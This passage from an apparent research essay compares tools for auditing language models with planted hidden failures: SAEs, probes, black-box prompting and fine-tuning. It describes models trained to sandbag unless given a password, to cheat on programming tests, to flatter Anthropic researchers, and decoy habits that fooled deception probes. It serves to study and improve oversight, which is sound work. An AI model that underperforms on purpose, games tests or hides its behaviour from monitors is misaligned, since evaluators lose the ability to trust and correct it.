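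SAEs did help with one of these easier models, which was critical of AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features and in 1 of 16 without them. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about specific laws. But two of the black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. The model was also one of the 12 that the team had used to develop its tools. With another model, trained to cheat on programming tests, the SAEs showed the agent a feature for the input and output format of competitive programming problems. That was close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and didn't discover the cheating.

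These results count against SAEs as a general aid to auditors, but they don't test a search for feature combinations. The SAE tool read features on 50 generic prompts, and nobody searched for inputs that would activate particular features. One of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped find this, perhaps because none of the generic prompts led the model to represent an Anthropic researcher. Having the model write user messages did help, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

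#### The sandbagging games

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game closer to the central example, a model that underperforms when tested. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models. It trained two, Cedar and Oak, to do worse on some evaluations unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but some had odd habits meant to mislead the blue team, which had to identify the sandbagging models.

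In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could use prompts, transcripts and activations. It classified only one model correctly, while random guessing would get two or three right on average. The team missed Cedar, which the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model's mistakes, and suspected all three benign models. One of these, Yew, was a copy of the benign reference model with extra layers that did nothing. An automated analyst flagged another benign model partly because its accuracy was "almost exactly 50%".

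The best evidence in this phase came from probes of the models' internals for deception, which gave clearly higher readings on Cedar than on the reference model across many evaluations. But the blue team didn't trust the readings enough to act on them. The red team had trained Oak and one benign model to use double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and both habits set off the probes. A third model looked suspicious only because the blue team had compared its readings with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the set was larger and more varied.

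In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. For each evaluation, it fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution and measured the improvement. Cedar improved sharply, so the team confidently identified it as a sandbagger. The team also cleared one benign model but dropped its earlier suspicion of Oak, and ended with two correct answers out of five. It had run out of time to train Oak on the one task where Oak sandbagged. The researchers later found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning can also raise a benign model's score, in one case by 10 points, so an improvement alone doesn't prove sandbagging.

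Nobody tried SAEs until after the game, when the researchers already knew the answers. On Cedar and Oak, the most active latents included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same evaluations, the most active latent in the ordinary Llama model was one for explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, which an evaluator could easily have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

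Sheshadri and colleagues say that black-box access was insufficient in this game. That is fair, but the blue team also had activations and still lost. Searching for feature combinations might not have helped either. The red team trained the underperformance directly, and Taylor and colleagues say that such models may have no clear concept of what they are doing. If Cedar only learned to answer like a weaker model, a search for "being tested" together with "withholding information" might find nothing. A model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals might have both features, but might also be better at resisting the tests.

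### How much access an assessor needs

Cywiński and colleagues note that outside assessors usually see only a new model's inputs and outputs before its release, despite calls for wider access, including the 2024 paper *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper and others. AuditBench shows that extra tools can distract an investigator from better ones, so wider access may not always help in practice, even though an assessor who has a model's weights can still run every black-box test.

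The opposite case also rests on AuditBench and on Cywiński and colleagues' results, in which black-box methods performed better. But those methods involve writing the start of the model's reply or having the model produce the user's next message, which a public chat service may not allow. A more useful question is what each further kind of access has added.

| Access | What it makes possible | Evidence |
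|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Conversations and system prompts | 35.5% success in AuditBench |
| Control of the raw text | Prefilled replies, simulated users, plain-text completion | 51.6 to 58.0% in AuditBench; over 90% for two of three kinds of secret |
| Fine-tuning | Training on correct solutions | Large improvements in both sandbaggers |
| Reading activations | Probes and SAEs | Correct but untrusted warning about Cedar |
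| Weights and gradients | Steering and searches such as EPO | Search for an audit trigger in ContextBench, guided by probes trained on examples |

On this evidence, assessors should ask first for control of the raw text and for fine-tuning. Both have had clear successes, and a developer could provide either without handing over the weights. The case for access to activations is weaker so far and depends on problems like Cedar, where the team found no sign of sandbagging in the outputs.

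Developers have reason not to share a model's weights, since they can't take back a copy that leaks. An assessor could instead send its code to run on the developer's machines and receive only the feature readings. It would then have to trust that the developer ran the code on the right model. The assessor could partly check this by including among the test inputs a few texts whose readings it had already checked in person.

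### A fair experiment

None of these studies compares a search for feature combinations with a good behavioural method on equal terms. An equal comparison would give a behavioural team, a feature-guided team and a mixed team the same models, compute and hours. The behavioural team should have control of the raw text, or the comparison would favour the other teams. The compute and time spent training SAEs and probes should count towards the feature-guided team's total, perhaps with a second set of results that leaves them out, for assessors who already have trained SAEs and probes.

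The planted failures should include some visible in ordinary replies, some that need a rare trigger, and some that the model shows only when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. The last group matters most because internal features should have an advantage there. The organisers should train each failure in more than one way, mix in plenty of unrelated data, and include benign models with odd habits. AuditBench, the secret-keeping models and the sandbagging games each showed that leaving out one of these can distort the result.

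A fourth team should receive the same tools as the mixed team, but with the feature labels shuffled. If it does as well as the mixed team, the real labels contributed nothing, and any advantage over the behavioural team came from something else, such as having more varied leads to follow. Every team should state which models have a planted failure, what it is, and which inputs produce it, and should lose points for reporting a failure in a benign model. For failures where the reply looks harmless, the organisers would need independent proof that the model was doing something wrong, such as a password that restores its full performance.

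The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the behavioural team finds half of the failures and the mixed team finds 70 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, each team would need to investigate about 90 faulty models, or fewer if the teams tend to succeed on the same ones. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, people spent 32 hours per model. At that rate, 90 models would take each team 2,880 hours. Language-model agents would therefore have to do most of the auditing. Human teams would repeat a small part of it to test whether people use the features better than the agents.
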